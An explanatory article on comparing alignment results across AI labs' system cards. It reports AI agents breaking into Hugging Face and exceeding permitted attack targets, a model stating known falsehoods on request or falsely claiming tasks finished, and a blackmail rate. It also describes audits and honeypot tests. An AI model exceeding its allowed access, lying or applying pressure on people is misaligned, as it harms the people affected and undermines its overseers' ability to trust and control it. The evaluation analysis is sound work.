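Recent system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI compare new models with older ones on current tests. Anthropic mainly uses an automated audit, in which one model puts the tested model through many invented situations and another scores the transcripts. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model on this audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on various measures.

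In September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression from Opus 5 in overall misconduct but an improvement on Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Whether it regressed therefore depends on which model a customer used before. It is safest to compare scores from the same system card, because Anthropic revises the audit. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, used an older version of the audit.

The overall score also combines changes in opposite directions. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was more willing than recent Claude models to state something it knew to be false when a system prompt asked it to and the harm seemed low. Both results concern honesty, so it would be misleading to say simply that the model became more or less honest.

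In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. It ran the test on GPT-6 Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released before the test existed. OpenAI's launch post for Astra reports that Sol went beyond the permitted target in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

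A gap of 48 points is too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size, but the comparison has limits. Sol ran without the public product's safeguards, so Astra should have run without them too. The designers also built the test around a known failure of OpenAI's earlier agents, and that failure was a likely target for improvement. If Astra's training included similar situations, the 0% may be as weak a guide to other misconduct as Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate was.

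OpenAI acknowledged part of this on 9 September, six days after publishing the card. It revised the alignment section to clarify which tests it had built after training and how its honeypot test related to training and to the Hugging Face incident. It added that finding no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

Re-running an old model can introduce a smaller problem if the model has changed since launch. The o1 figures in the o3 card came from the latest version of o1, and OpenAI noted that they might differ slightly from those it published at launch. This is the right comparison for a customer deciding whether to switch that day, but tracking a trend over releases would also require results for o1 as first released.
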